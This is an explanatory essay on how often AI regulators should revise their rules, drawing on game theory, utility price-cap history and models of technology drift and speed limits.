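The risk starts at 2, and a quick regulator overshoots because it keeps raising the charge when the developer has barely begun to respond. By the time the risk falls, the charge is too high and the regulator has to lower it. Meanwhile, the developer pays too much and may find it hard to plan.

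The threshold of six is only a rough guide. A regulator at one-fifth of the developer's speed is in the spiral range but overshoots by just 0.01 per cent or so. The threshold also depends on the cost of regulating. With c = 3, spirals occur for τ between 1/9 and 1, so a smooth approach needs a regulator at least nine times slower than the developer.

The EU probably falls on the smooth side. It first revised the AI Act after 23 months, and a company that builds a model every six weeks would build about sixteen in that time. If each revision and each new model closed a similar share of the gap to its maker's goal, τ would be about 0.06. The comparison is crude because a single revision can change much more than a single model does, but it suggests that AI regulators have little reason to worry about moving too fast for the developer to respond.

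All five regulators in the table end at a charge of 1, including the one that moves ten times faster than the developer. A regulator that knows the developer's response in advance does not have to be slow to reach the leader's outcome, but it does have to stay there. Speed matters much more to a regulator that has to discover the response by watching.

### How update frequency decides who leads

Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, studied this question for algorithms that make decisions about people. For example, a bank uses credit scores to decide on loans, and applicants open extra credit cards to raise their scores. Earlier work treated the bank as the leader and assumed that applicants respond at once. Zrnic and colleagues instead let both sides learn over time, in periods during which the slower side moves once and the faster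 side moves many times. The bank knows how quickly applicants adapt and chooses whether to move slower or faster than they do.

Their main theorem shows that when one side moves much more slowly than the other, play approaches the Stackelberg equilibrium in which the slower side leads, whether that is the decision-maker or the applicants. The faster side almost reaches its best response before the slower side moves again, so the slower side in effect chooses among outcomes that already include that response.

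The theorem's result differs from the case of the regulator whose charge slowly falls to 0 because the theorem assumes that the slower decision-maker judges each rule by its loss after the applicants have adapted, which amounts to following the total derivative. It similarly assumes that slower applicants learn to choose actions that work well after the algorithm has reacted. Zrnic and colleagues cite research on ride-hailing drivers who logged off together, waited for the platform's pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the apparent shortage, and then logged back on.

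The decision-maker sometimes does better by following, and so can the people it is judging. In one of Zrnic and colleagues' examples, a decision-maker predicts an outcome from a feature that applicants can inflate by up to B. Suppose each unit of the true feature adds one unit to the outcome, the feature has a variance of 1, and B is 2. If the decision-maker leads, it expects the full inflation of 2 and cuts the feature's weight to 0.2. Its avoidable loss is 0.40, and the applicants raise their predicted outcome by 0.40. If the applicants lead, they inflate by only 1, because inflating more would make the decision-maker reduce the weight further. The weight is then 0.5, the decision-maker's avoidable loss is 0.25, and the applicants gain 0.50. When B is 1 or less, the order makes no difference.

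Zrnic and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of a yes-or-no classifier, run for 50,000 periods with the faster side moving 200 times for each move by the slower side. When applicants could change their features by up to 2 and half or fewer of them truly qualified, both sides did better with the applicants leading. It made no difference who led when nine-tenths of the applicants qualified or when the limit was 1. Simulations in which feature changes were penalized rather than capped gave similar results.

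In the numerical example, the regulator would lose by letting the developer lead, and the developer would gain. Applicants who lead hold back because the decision-maker responds to an inflated feature by trusting it less, which hurts them. The developer would have no such reason to hold back, because the regulator would respond with no charge at all.

Each side would therefore like to be the slower one. Zrnic and colleagues warn that if both sides slow down to lead, they might never interact. A developer that releases a model every few weeks can still be slow in other respects. For example, if it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, it can't take them back, and the regulator has to respond to a release that has already happened.

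### When the slower learner follows

A player can be slow because it rarely changes its strategy or because it takes a long time to settle on one. Two-timescale theory, in which the slower player leads, describes only the first kind of slowness. The second kind can reverse that result, as Xu, Yachbes and Zhang (2026) found in *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms* when they made learning algorithms play against each other.

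One game Xu and colleagues studied is Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different ways of doing so. If both choose A, the first player earns 1 and the second 0.1. If both choose B, the payoffs are reversed, and if their choices differ, both earn nothing. The researchers paired a fast-learning algorithm with one that learned roughly half as fast. Averaged over 100 runs of 1,000 turns, the fast learner earned 0.70 per turn and the slow one 0.36. When they matched the learning rates, the payoffs were almost equal, at 0.53 and 0.55.

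Both algorithms started out choosing almost at random. The fast one settled on its preferred action first, so the slow one's best choice was to adapt to that action. Xu and colleagues call the slow learner a Stackelberg follower and note that earlier work suggests the opposite.

A legislature that is still debating a bill resembles this slow learner. It has not committed to anything, and in the meantime developers choose product designs and customers build businesses on them. The EU was in this position on general-purpose AI until it adopted the AI Act in 2024. A statute already in force and hard to amend is slow in the sense that favours the leader. This reversal requires a game with more than one equilibrium, which the numerical example does not have. Technical standards may be closer to Battle of the Sexes, because everyone gains from agreeing on one but each side has a favourite.

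### Learning the response from outcomes

In practice, no regulator knows that one unit of charge reduces the risk by exactly one unit. A regulator does not see developers' costs, so it cannot compute the indirect effect from theory. It can still measure the total effect by changing the rule slightly, waiting for developers to adapt, and comparing its loss before and after.

The timing of an evaluation can reverse its conclusion. Suppose the charge in the numerical example is 0.5 and the developer has settled at a risk of 1.5, so the regulator's loss is 1.25. The regulator then raises the charge to 0.6. If it waits until the developer has reduced its risk to 1.4, it measures a loss of 1.16 and concludes that it should raise the charge further. If it measures the day after the change, the risk is still 1.5, so the loss is about 1.31 and the regulator concludes that the increase was a mistake.

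How long the regulator waits also determines the final charge. After a wait of w units of time, the developer has made a share s = 1 − e^(−w) of its full adjustment, so the regulator measures a slope of cθ − sx instead of cθ − x. With c = 1, the regulator stops changing the charge when θ = s(2 − θ), which gives θ = 2s/(1 + s).

| Wait w | Share of the response visible | Final charge θ | Final risk x | Regulator's loss |
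|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 22% | 0.36 | 1.64 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 0.56 | 1.44 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 63% | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 86% | 0.93 | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.00 |

A regulator that does not wait ends at the Nash equilibrium, and one that waits long enough ends at the Stackelberg equilibrium. Slowness helps the regulator here because it gives the developer time to reveal its response. Most of the benefit comes early, since a regulator that sees only 39 per cent of the response still gets about four-fifths of the possible reduction in its loss.

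Ratto, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Extremum Seeking Converges to Stackelberg Equilibrium*, found the same dependence in control engineering. In their method, each of two controllers constantly makes small changes to its own setting and measures only its own cost. Earlier work had shown that this brings them close to a Nash equilibrium. Ratto and colleagues kept the equations and changed only the tuning, so that the follower settles between the leader's changes, and proved that the controllers then end up near a Stackelberg equilibrium. Their proof covers one leader and one follower with one setting each.

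Maheshwari, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Follower Agnostic Learning in Stackelberg Games*, worked out how long a leader should wait. In each round of their method, the leader tries its current rule and a slightly different one, gives the followers K steps to adapt to each, and then moves towards the rule with the better outcome. One part of the leader's error shrinks as the number of rounds grows, and the other depends on how far the followers still are from settling after K steps. More rounds do not remove the second part, just as repeating the procedure does not help an impatient regulator in the table. If the followers close a fixed share of their remaining gap to equilibrium at each step, K needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Maheshwari and colleagues tested the method by simulating road tolls in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, with a planner who could see congestion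 but did not know where drivers were going.

Two features of the method are harder for a regulator to reproduce. First, the simulated followers face both rules from the same starting point. A regulator would need two comparable groups of firms, or have to wait for the effects of the first trial to fade before starting the next. Second, the followers adapt without thinking about future rounds. A developer that knows about the trial could delay its adjustment to make the charge look ineffective, although *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) finds that an uninformed leader can learn effectively against a fully informed follower in most games.

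Learning from outcomes can also take a very long time. Zrnic and colleagues study a slow decision-maker that uses a similar method, and prove that its average shortfall after N periods is at most proportional to N^(−1/4). Halving that bound takes sixteen times as many periods. The bound also grows with the number of settings in the rule, so a rule with many provisions takes longer to tune than a single charge.

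Simple cases can go much faster. In another of Chasnov and colleagues' experiments, with 20 new participants, the machine set its action as a fixed multiple of the human's. It tried two nearby multiples, compared its own costs under each and adjusted the multiple. After about ten rounds, its average cost was statistically indistinguishable from the lowest possible, and the participants' costs had risen. The machine had only one number to learn and each trial was short, whereas a regulator that revises its rule every two years makes only five comparisons in a decade.

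## When is a regulator better off revising its rules rarely?

A regulator that revises its rule every two years learns slowly from outcomes, yet many economists would advise it to revise even less often. Firms act on what they expect a rule to be in future, so frequent revision can make them distrust a good rule. They also know that the regulator watches how well they perform, so frequent revision can lead them to hide what they are able to do. Economists developed the theory of both problems for taxes, inflation and monopoly utilities, and telephone regulation since the 1980s provides some evidence.

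### Why a good rule is tempting to abandon

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government can make the best decision at every moment and still do worse than if it had committed to a rule in advance. Economists call this *time inconsistency*: the best policy to announce is no longer the best one to carry out once people have acted on it. One example is a flood plain where nobody ought to build. If people were sure that the government would never build dams and levees there, they would stay away. But once houses stand on the plain, protecting them makes sense. People foresee this, so they build, and the government then builds the levees.

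The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2004) points out in *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* that the problem arises even when a government wants exactly what its citizens want and no unexpected events occur. The academy traces the central bank reforms that many countries began in the early 1990s to Kydland and Prescott's research.

The same problem arises in the numerical example, where a regulator that can reset the charge after the developer has chosen always picks zero. A developer that expects this chooses x = 2.

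Most regulators are neither fully bound nor entirely free. Suppose the developer makes a choice that it must live with for ten years, such as the design of its data centres, and the regulator can hold the charge for only a share s of that time before it gives in and drops it to zero. The developer faces an average charge of sθ and responds with x = 2 − sθ. With c = 1, the regulator's average loss is

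½(2 − sθ)² + ½sθ²,

which is lowest at θ = 2/(1 + s). The regulator's loss then also comes to 2/(1 + s). If the charge lasts two years out of ten, the loss is 1.67. It falls to 1.33 for a charge that lasts five years, and to 1 for one that lasts all ten. A regulator that cannot hold its rule for long also has to start with a harsher one: the best charge is 1.67 if it lasts two years and 1 if it lasts ten.

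Kydland and Prescott also simulated a government that repeatedly estimates how firms respond to an investment tax credit and resets the credit based on the estimate. It makes the same mistake as a regulator that follows the partial derivative, because each time it takes the firms' behaviour as given. The process usually settled down, but the researchers could always find a fixed formula that did better. In one simulation, the first two revisions helped, but later ones left the economy worse off than if the government had never varied the credit. In another, each revision caused larger swings than the last.

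Kydland and Prescott proposed making rules hard to change except in emergencies. They suggested that Congress could pass tax and monetary rules that take effect only after two years, by which time the temptation of the moment would usually have passed. They wanted to create a delay on purpose, whereas the AI Act's critics treat its long drafting delay as a defect.

### Speed weakens the temptation

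A regulator gains from breaking its word only until firms react. A developer that replaces its models every few weeks can react much faster than people who have built houses on a flood plain, so it would not stay at x = 1 for long after the regulator abolished the charge. One unit of time is again the time the developer needs to close about 63 per cent of its gap. When the regulator abolishes the charge, its loss drops from 1 to 0.5, and the risk then climbs from 1 towards 2 as 2 − e^(−t). The loss is back at 1 after about half a unit, and after 1.13 units the extra losses equal what the regulator saved at first. If a unit is three months, the savings are gone in less than four months, so a regulator that looks even a year ahead has no reason to abolish the charge.

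*Price cap regulation with limited commitment* (Bouvard and Jullien, 2025) finds something similar in a model of telecom networks. A company builds a network, and a regulator that cares only about customers caps the price and can change the cap at random moments. Once the network is built, the regulator is tempted to cut the price to the running cost, which would stop the company from investing. The company protects itself by building too little. Customers of a small network would soon suffer if investment stopped, so the regulator leaves the price alone. Equipment that wears out quickly protects the company in the same way.

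As a numerical example of their conditions, suppose the discount rate is 5 per cent and the keenest customer is willing to pay running costs plus four times the yearly capital cost of a connection.

| Equipment that wears out each year | Network meets full demand if revisions are at least this far apart, on average | Steady investment is impossible if revisions are closer than this |
|---|---|---|
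| 10% | 20 years | 4 years |
| 25% | 5 years | 17 months |
| 50% | 2.2 years | 8 months |

Orange, a telecom operator with an interest in stable prices, paid for part of this research. The funding does not affect the algebra, but the assumption that the regulator ignores the company's profits makes the temptation as strong as possible. For AI, the table suggests that long commitments matter most for rules that affect data centres and other long-lived investments, and much less for rules about individual models, which developers soon replace.

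### The ratchet effect

Revision causes a different problem when the regulator learns from the firm's own performance. A firm that shows it can do better faces a tougher rule next time, so it holds back. The economist Martin Weitzman analysed this *ratchet effect* in 1980 for planners who raise next year's target whenever a factory beats this year's. Suppose a factory earns a bonus b for each unit above its target, and the planner adds a share m of any excess to the next target. An extra unit today earns b but makes later bonuses harder to get. At a discount rate r, the factory is left with

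b × r/(r + m).

If r is 5 per cent and the planner adds half of the excess, the factory keeps only an eleventh of its bonus.

Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985) and Laffont and Tirole (1988) extended the idea to a regulator that does not know a firm's costs. According to Bouvard and Jullien's summary, a firm with low costs in these models may conceal them if the regulator can use the information later.

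The numerical example shows how an AI developer might conceal its ability to reduce risk. Suppose the regulator does not know whether it faces the usual developer, which removes one unit of risk per unit of charge, or a less capable one, which removes half a unit. The best charge is 1 for the usual developer and 0.8 for the less capable one. The regulator starts at 0.8 and plans to set the next charge after seeing how the developer responds.

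| What the capable developer does | Risk under the first rule | Its yearly loss under the first rule | Next charge | Its yearly loss under the next rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds fully | 1.2 | 1.28 | 1 | 1.50 |
| Imitates the less capable developer | 1.6 | 1.36 | 0.8 | 1.28 |

Imitation costs the developer 0.08 a year at first and saves it 0.22 a year later. Unlike the learners in two-timescale models, this developer plans ahead, which exposes the public to a higher risk. A longer revision interval makes imitation less attractive because the developer waits longer for the saving. If both rules last T years and the developer discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, imitation is worthwhile only when T is less than about ten years. The regulator also has to judge the developer on the whole period, because a developer judged only on the final year needs to hold back only in that year.

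### How long should a price cap last?

Utility regulators have faced the ratchet for decades. Under *rate-of-return regulation*, the traditional American method, a regulator sets prices that cover a company's costs plus a fair profit. A company that cuts its costs soon has to cut its prices too, so it has little reason to try. Under a *price cap*, the regulator fixes the path of prices in advance and lets the company keep whatever it saves until the next review. The time during which the price rule stays fixed is called the *regulatory lag*.

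Armstrong, Rees and Vickers (1991), in *Optimal regulatory lag under price cap regulation*, studied how long a regulator should wait between price reviews. Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, explain the trade-off with two extreme cases. If a company can't influence its costs, the regulator should review prices often to keep them in line with costs, because there is no cost-cutting effort to reward. If customers buy the same amount whatever the price, the regulator should review prices rarely, because prices above cost do little harm to efficiency and the long wait gives the company a strong reason to cut costs.

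To see how the trade-off might work out for customers, suppose that just after a review a company can find a permanent cut in its yearly costs, and that the effort needed rises with the square of the cut. At the next review, T years later, the regulator passes the whole saving to customers. With a discount rate of 10 per cent, the company keeps a share 1 − e^(−0.1T) of the saving's total value, and the size of the cut it chooses is proportional to that share.

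| Regulatory lag T | Share of the saving the company keeps | Customers' gain, compared with the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% | 34% |
| 2 years | 18% | 59% |
| 5 years | 39% | 95% |
| 7 years | 50% | 100% |
| 10 years | 63% | 93% |
| 20 years | 86% | 47% |

Customers lose more from a very short lag than from a moderately long one, because a very short lag leads the company to find hardly any savings to pass on. The calculation makes long lags look slightly better than they are, since it ignores customers whom a high price puts off. It also covers only savings found at the start of the period. A company that finds one a year before the review would keep about a tenth of its value, and may prefer to wait until after the review.

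Regulators have not chosen their lags in this way. *Good Regulatory Lags for Price Cap and Rolling Cap contracts* notes that most contracts last four to five years for reasons unrelated to optimality. Cowan (2002), in *Price-cap regulation*, observes that the usual lags, four or five years in Britain and about two in the United States, match the time between elections.

Very long lags are also hard to believe. Cowan doubts that anyone would expect a regulator to leave a price alone for twenty years, through oil shocks and other upheavals. Keeping a price fixed can also be a mistake. In 2000 and 2001, California capped the prices that electricity distributors charged households but made them buy power on the open wholesale market. When wholesale prices rose far above the cap, the distributors quickly went bankrupt, and the state had to step in.

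### British Telecom's price cap, 1984 to 2006

Britain privatised British Telecom (BT) in 1984, and the economist Stephen Littlechild designed its price cap. The average price of a basket of services could rise each year by no more than RPI − X, where RPI is retail price inflation and X is a fixed number. With inflation at 5 per cent and X at 3, the average price could rise by up to 2 per cent. The basket at first contained line rentals and directly dialled calls within the country, according to Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament.

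| From | Limit on the yearly price change | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | RPI − 3 | Privatisation; fixed for five years |
| 1989 | RPI − 4.5 | Scheduled reset, for four years |
| 1991 | RPI − 6.25 | Early change, with international calls added to the basket |
| 1993 | RPI − 7.5 | Scheduled reset, for four years |
| 1997 | RPI − X, with X between 5 and 9 in the regulator's proposal | Scheduled reset, for four years |
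| August 2002 | No rise in cash terms | Four-year control |
| January 2006 | RPI + 0 | Planned relaxation as competition grew |
| August 2006 | None | The control lapsed |

The proposal for 1997 comes from The Independent, and the last three rows come from Ofcom's *Retail Price Controls* (2006). Ofcom replaced Oftel, the regulator that supervised BT until 2003.

A minister told Parliament that BT's capped prices fell by about 27 per cent in real terms between privatisation and February 1992 (Hansard 1992). The caps account for nearly all of that fall, since they required five yearly cuts of 3 per cent, two of 4.5 and one of 6.25, which compound to 26.6 per cent.

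The rising X looks like a ratchet, and Oftel did take BT's success into account when it set X. Green (1997), in *Has Price Cap Regulation of U.K. Utilities Been a Success?*, describes how Oftel's staff built a financial model of BT in 1988, when the company was earning more than its cost of capital, and picked the X that would remove the excess profit by the end of the next four years. Littlechild (2024) remarks in a lecture that Oftel raised X to 4.5 without explaining why. Because Oftel did not cut prices at once, BT kept part of its gains for several more years. BT went on reporting high profits, so the prospect of a tougher cap did not stop it from cutting costs, though it may have cut them less than it could have.

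The change in 1991 came only two years into a four-year control, but it was closer to a renegotiation than to a broken promise. Oftel had to get BT's agreement or take the dispute to the competition authority. BT accepted the higher X together with more freedom to offer discounts to large customers, and its shares rose relative to the market afterwards.

Littlechild found it harder to keep to his own design. As Britain's electricity regulator in the 1990s, he inherited five-year price caps on the regional distribution companies that turned out to be far too generous. In *Incentive Regulation from the Inside* (Littlechild, 2024), he recalls that the media wanted him to tighten them early. He waited for the scheduled review and then announced large cuts. Northern Electric, one of the companies, was fighting off a takeover and promised its shareholders a payout worth twice what investors had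 paid for the whole company four years earlier. After a political row, Littlechild reopened the review in March 1995, before the new caps had taken effect, and three months later he announced further price cuts of about 10 per cent. Green notes that the law allowed this only because one stage of consultation remained.

### Price caps in American states

American states changed their telephone regulation at different times, which let economists compare them. Cowan reproduces Ai and Sappington's count of the methods the fifty states used to regulate local telephone companies.

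| Year | Rate-of-return regulation | Price caps | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1990 | 25 | 1 | 24 |
| 1995 | 20 | 9 | 21 |
| 1999 | 12 | 35 | 3 |

Most of the other methods either froze prices for a time or made companies share high profits with customers. Ai and Sappington found that companies modernised their networks more under all three kinds of incentive regulation than under the traditional method. Costs tended to be lower under price freezes, but price caps and profit sharing lowered them only where companies faced enough local competition. Businesses paid less for local calls under price caps, but households did not. Resende, who compared each company with the most efficient ones, also linked incentive regulation with greater efficiency. Mathios and Rogers found that most of AT&T's long-distance prices were significantly lower in states that gave the company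 more freedom to set them.

Cowan's review reports the direction of these effects but not their size, and he warns that Mathios and Rogers did not prove that the regulation caused the lower prices. States chose their own methods, and those that adopted price caps may have differed in other ways. The studies support the idea that companies work harder when they can keep their savings for a while, but because they compare kinds of regulation rather than lengths of lag, they don't show whether a regulator should wait two years or five.

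### Why the EU moved from three years to five

Under EU law, national telecom regulators periodically review each market to decide whether any company is still powerful enough to need special rules. In 2006, Ofcom planned its next full review of household telephone services for 2007 because it wanted the effects of recent changes to show first. EU law later set a maximum of three years between reviews, and the European Electronic Communications Code of 2018 extended it to five, mainly to give investors certainty. A company that lays fibre recovers its money over many years and will build more readily if it knows the rules will last. Regulators can still act before the five years are up.

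But five years is short compared with the life of such assets. Cowan gives the example of water reservoirs, whose cost companies may spread over 150 years, and points out that no regulator can bind its successors. He thinks companies that invest on this scale will need some legal guarantee of their returns as well as a long lag.

### Are AI risks too hard to measure?

Prices and costs are far easier to measure than the risks of an AI system. Oftel could tell from BT's profits that its price cap was too loose, and it corrected the cap at the next review. A lax AI rule does not show up in a developer's accounts, and the harm it permits may be rare or come late. A regulator that waits five years for evidence may therefore have no more than it started with.

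Telecom regulators had a similar difficulty with service quality. Armstrong and Sappington explain that a company under a price cap pays the full cost of better service but cannot charge customers for its full value, so it tends to provide too little. Regulators therefore often add separate rewards and penalties for quality. For example, after complaints about BT's service in 1987, Oftel got BT to compensate customers for slow repairs. Cowan judges that falling quality has not been much of a problem in Britain outside the railways, but regulators there could count faults and late trains.

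AI safety has more in common with service quality than with price, since the developer pays for it and much of the benefit goes to others. If a rule fixes only what the regulator can measure, such as training compute, developers have a reason to spend less on other aspects of safety, and a long revision interval gives them more time to do so. Revising the rule more often would let the regulator close gaps sooner after someone finds them, though it would not make the risks easier to measure.

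Commitment is also worth less when the rule is bad. Armstrong and Sappington note that a regulator swayed by industry can use binding promises to lock in rules that harm the public. Short-sighted regulators can use them to pass costs on to later generations. AI developers help write many of the rules that apply to them, so this danger is realistic for AI.

The ratchet effect carries over more easily, because it depends only on the regulator learning from firms. If a safety agency raised its testing standard whenever one developer showed it could exceed it, developers would have a reason to keep cheap safety methods to themselves. The agency could reduce that incentive by promising to leave the standard alone for several years.

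Such a promise does more harm when the technology moves quickly. BT's X rose by 4.5 points in nine years, which roughly shows how far the first cap was from the right one. On the faster estimate of algorithmic progress, the compute needed for a given AI capability falls to a sixth in a year.

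## What is lost when the technology moves between revisions?

A regulator that promises to leave a rule alone for several years gives developers something to rely on, but the technology keeps changing during those years. The numerical example has so far ignored this by keeping the developer's preferred level of risk, a, at 2. Suppose instead that a rises at a steady speed v, perhaps because new methods make riskier products profitable. A charge that was right when the regulator set it then becomes more wrong each day. The formulas below measure the resulting loss. They extend the numerical example and are not taken from a published model. They assume that the drift is steady, that the regulator keeps its charge fixed between revisions, and that the developer responds to the charge at once.

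### How the error grows

For any value of a, the developer chooses x = a − θ, and the regulator's best commitment is a charge of a/(1 + c). With c = 1, the best charge is half of a. The regulator's loss rises on both sides of that charge like the sides of a bowl, so an error twice as large costs four times as much. If a has moved by m since the last revision, the charge is too low by m/(1 + c), and the regulator's *excess loss*, compared with the loss under the best charge, is

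m²/(2(1 + c)).

The table follows a charge of 1 for three years, with c = 1 and a rising by 1 a year.

| Years since revision | Preferred risk a | Best charge | Actual risk x | Regulator's loss | Loss under the best charge | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 2.5 | 4 | 8.5 | 6.25 | 2.25 |

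After t years, a has moved by vt. The average of t² over T years is T²/3, so the average excess loss of a rule that stays fixed for T years is

v²T²/(6(1 + c)).

With T = 3 this comes to 0.75, and the third year accounts for 70 per cent of it. The regulator's whole loss averages 4 over the three years, and the other 3.25 would remain even if the regulator reset its charge every day, because a technology with a higher a costs more to control.

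### How often to revise

Revising a rule also costs something: studies, hearings, lawsuits, and the work firms do to comply with the new version. If each revision costs K, the regulator pays K/T a year on top of the excess loss. The sum is lowest when

T = (3(1 + c)K/v²)^(1/3).

With v = 1 and c = 1, a three-year interval between revisions is best if each revision costs K = 4.5. The regulator then spends 1.5 a year on revision and loses 0.75 a year because its rule is out of date. At the best interval, spending on revision is twice the loss from an outdated rule, whatever the values of v, c and K. An agency that spends less than twice that loss on revision is revising too rarely.

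Because of the cube root, the best interval changes less than proportionally with the cost of a revision or the speed of the technology. If a revision costs eight times as much, the best interval only doubles. If the technology moves twice as fast, the best interval falls from 3 years to 1.9, whereas a proportional change would bring it to 1.5. The average excess loss still rises from 0.75 to 1.19, so even a regulator that always picks the best interval does worse when the technology speeds up.

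### Old evidence

So far the regulator has set each charge using the value of a on the day the charge applies. With a drafting delay D, the rule is already out of date by vD on its first day, and the average excess loss becomes

v²(T² + 3TD + 3D²)/(6(1 + c)).

| Revision interval T | Drafting delay D | Average excess loss (v = 1, c = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0 | 0.08 |
| 3 years | 0 | 0.75 |
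| 3 years | 1 year | 1.75 |
| 1 year | 3 years | 3.08 |

A regulator that revises every year on three-year-old evidence loses four times as much as one that revises every three years on fresh evidence. The yearly rule is always three to four years behind, while the three-year rule is at most three years behind.

The AI Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems have a drafting delay of at least 80 months, and the EU first amended the Act after 23 months. If the EU kept revising at that interval, halving the interval would cut the excess loss by only an eighth, while halving the drafting delay would cut it by about two-thirds. These fractions do not depend on v, but the loss itself does, so neither reduction would help much when the technology a rule covers hardly changes.

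### Aiming ahead

A regulator that knows how fast a is rising can set its charge for the middle of the rule's life. In the three-year case it would charge 1.75 from the start, which is too much for the first eighteen months and too little for the rest. This halves the largest error and cuts the average excess loss to a quarter, from 0.75 to 0.19. The regulator can also allow for a drafting delay by setting the charge for the value of a it expects D + T/2 years after the date of its evidence. If its forecast is right, the delay adds nothing to the loss.

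Regulators would find this hard to defend. On the first day the evidence supports a charge of 1, and the firms paying 1.75 would probably sue. The forecast may also be wrong. Between August and October 2026, a METR team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. The team tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found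 most informative, so outsiders cannot easily check these figures.

Suppose a regulator with T = 3 and D = 1 expects a to rise by 1 a year, but the drift speeds up by one of these factors just after the regulator gathers its evidence.

| True speed v | Excess loss, no allowance for drift | Excess loss, forecast of 1 | Excess loss, correct forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.12 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 1.4 | 3.43 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
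| 1.9 | 6.32 | 1.94 | 0.68 |
| 2.9 | 14.72 | 7.22 | 1.58 |

Writing a rule for where the technology is expected to be lowers the loss even when the forecast is poor, as long as the forecast speed is less than twice the true speed. But legislators usually write rules for current technology, as California did when it adopted a compute threshold that was already two years old. And if AI keeps speeding up its own development, any forecast based on past speed will be too low.

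### Slowing the technology instead

In the formula without a drafting delay, v and T appear only as a product, so halving the technology's speed reduces the excess loss exactly as much as revising twice as often. With a delay, halving the speed does more, because it has the same effect as halving both T and D. When T = 3 and D = 1, it cuts the loss from 1.75 to 0.44, while revising twice as often would cut it only to 0.81. A slower technology also reduces the part of the loss that no revision can remove.

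Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, give a different reason for limiting speed. In their model, society does not know at first whether a technology is good or harmful. Society learns *by doing*, as a firm deploys the technology more widely, and *by waiting*, as side effects emerge over time. The firm can't undo deployment. It also cares less about harm, or more about gains, than society does, and it may know things the regulator does not.

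The economists define an *adaptive speed limit* as a cap on how far the firm may scale up by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it ran the technology itself, and adjusts it as information arrives. The firm pays nothing while it stays below the cap, unlike the developer in the numerical example, who pays for every unit of risk.

A made-up example shows how the speed limit works. A technology has a 60 per cent chance of being good, bringing society a benefit of 1 a year, and a 40 per cent chance of being harmful, doing society harm of 2 a year. The example covers three years, and everyone learns which it is after the first. If the firm deploys at once and for all three years, society's expected result is 3 × (0.6 − 0.8) = −0.6. If the firm waits a year and deploys only after good news, the expected result is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. A firm that receives all the benefit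 but bears only a tenth of the harm expects 3 × (0.6 − 0.08) = 1.56 from deploying at once and 1.2 from waiting, so it will wait only if someone makes it. The speed limit here is no deployment in the first year, and deployment afterwards only if the news is good.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that such a limit gives the best guaranteed result, whatever the firm knows and whatever its attitude to risk. The worst case for the regulator is a firm that knows nothing extra, and in that case the limit does as well as direct control. A firm that knows more may choose to go slower than the cap. In the small case, a firm that privately found out the technology was harmful would hold back on its own, since even a tenth of the harm is a loss. A firm that privately knew it was good would still have to wait, and society would lose a year's gain of 1 in exchange for a guarantee that does not rely on the firm's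 word.

Their second theorem shows that when the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never want to abandon midway. After bad news the regulator wants to keep the cap, and after good news it wants to raise the cap, which is what the policy already does. The regulator in the numerical example, by contrast, is tempted to drop its charge once the developer has complied.

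Part of that difference comes from what Koh and Sanguanmoo's model leaves out. Its regulator pays nothing to enforce the cap, so dropping the cap would save nothing. The regulator also moves the cap as soon as it learns something, with no drafting delay. A legislature that needs two years to change a cap would hold back a good technology for that long and would do nothing useful after bad news. The economists leave open where the limits should be, who should decide, and how to monitor and enforce them.

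An extension of the model covers harms that people can learn to prevent, for example through safety research. In this extension, the same kind of limit is still the best policy, and waiting is worth more because it gives researchers time.

AI companies have discussed something similar. Kaplan writes that, under the common limits Pachocki proposed, each developer would commit not to cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. The companies would set their own caps, although Koh and Sanguanmoo's argument for a limit starts from the premise that firms take more risk than society wants.

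### Six weeks without pretraining

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing its risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (end of November 2026) proposed a law with five principles, including speed limits, and described steps Anthropic had taken alone. The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its makers intend. No incident had prompted the delay.

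The next day, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that the delay sets dangerous capabilities back by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The figure is small because Anthropic postponed one training run and continued its other research.

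In the drift formula, a one-off pause that sets the technology, a, back by d days has the same effect as shortening the drafting delay by d days. For a regulator that needs a year to draft a rule, Anthropic's pause would be equivalent to shortening that year by less than 1 per cent. A measure has to slow every generation of models to lower v, the speed at which the technology moves.

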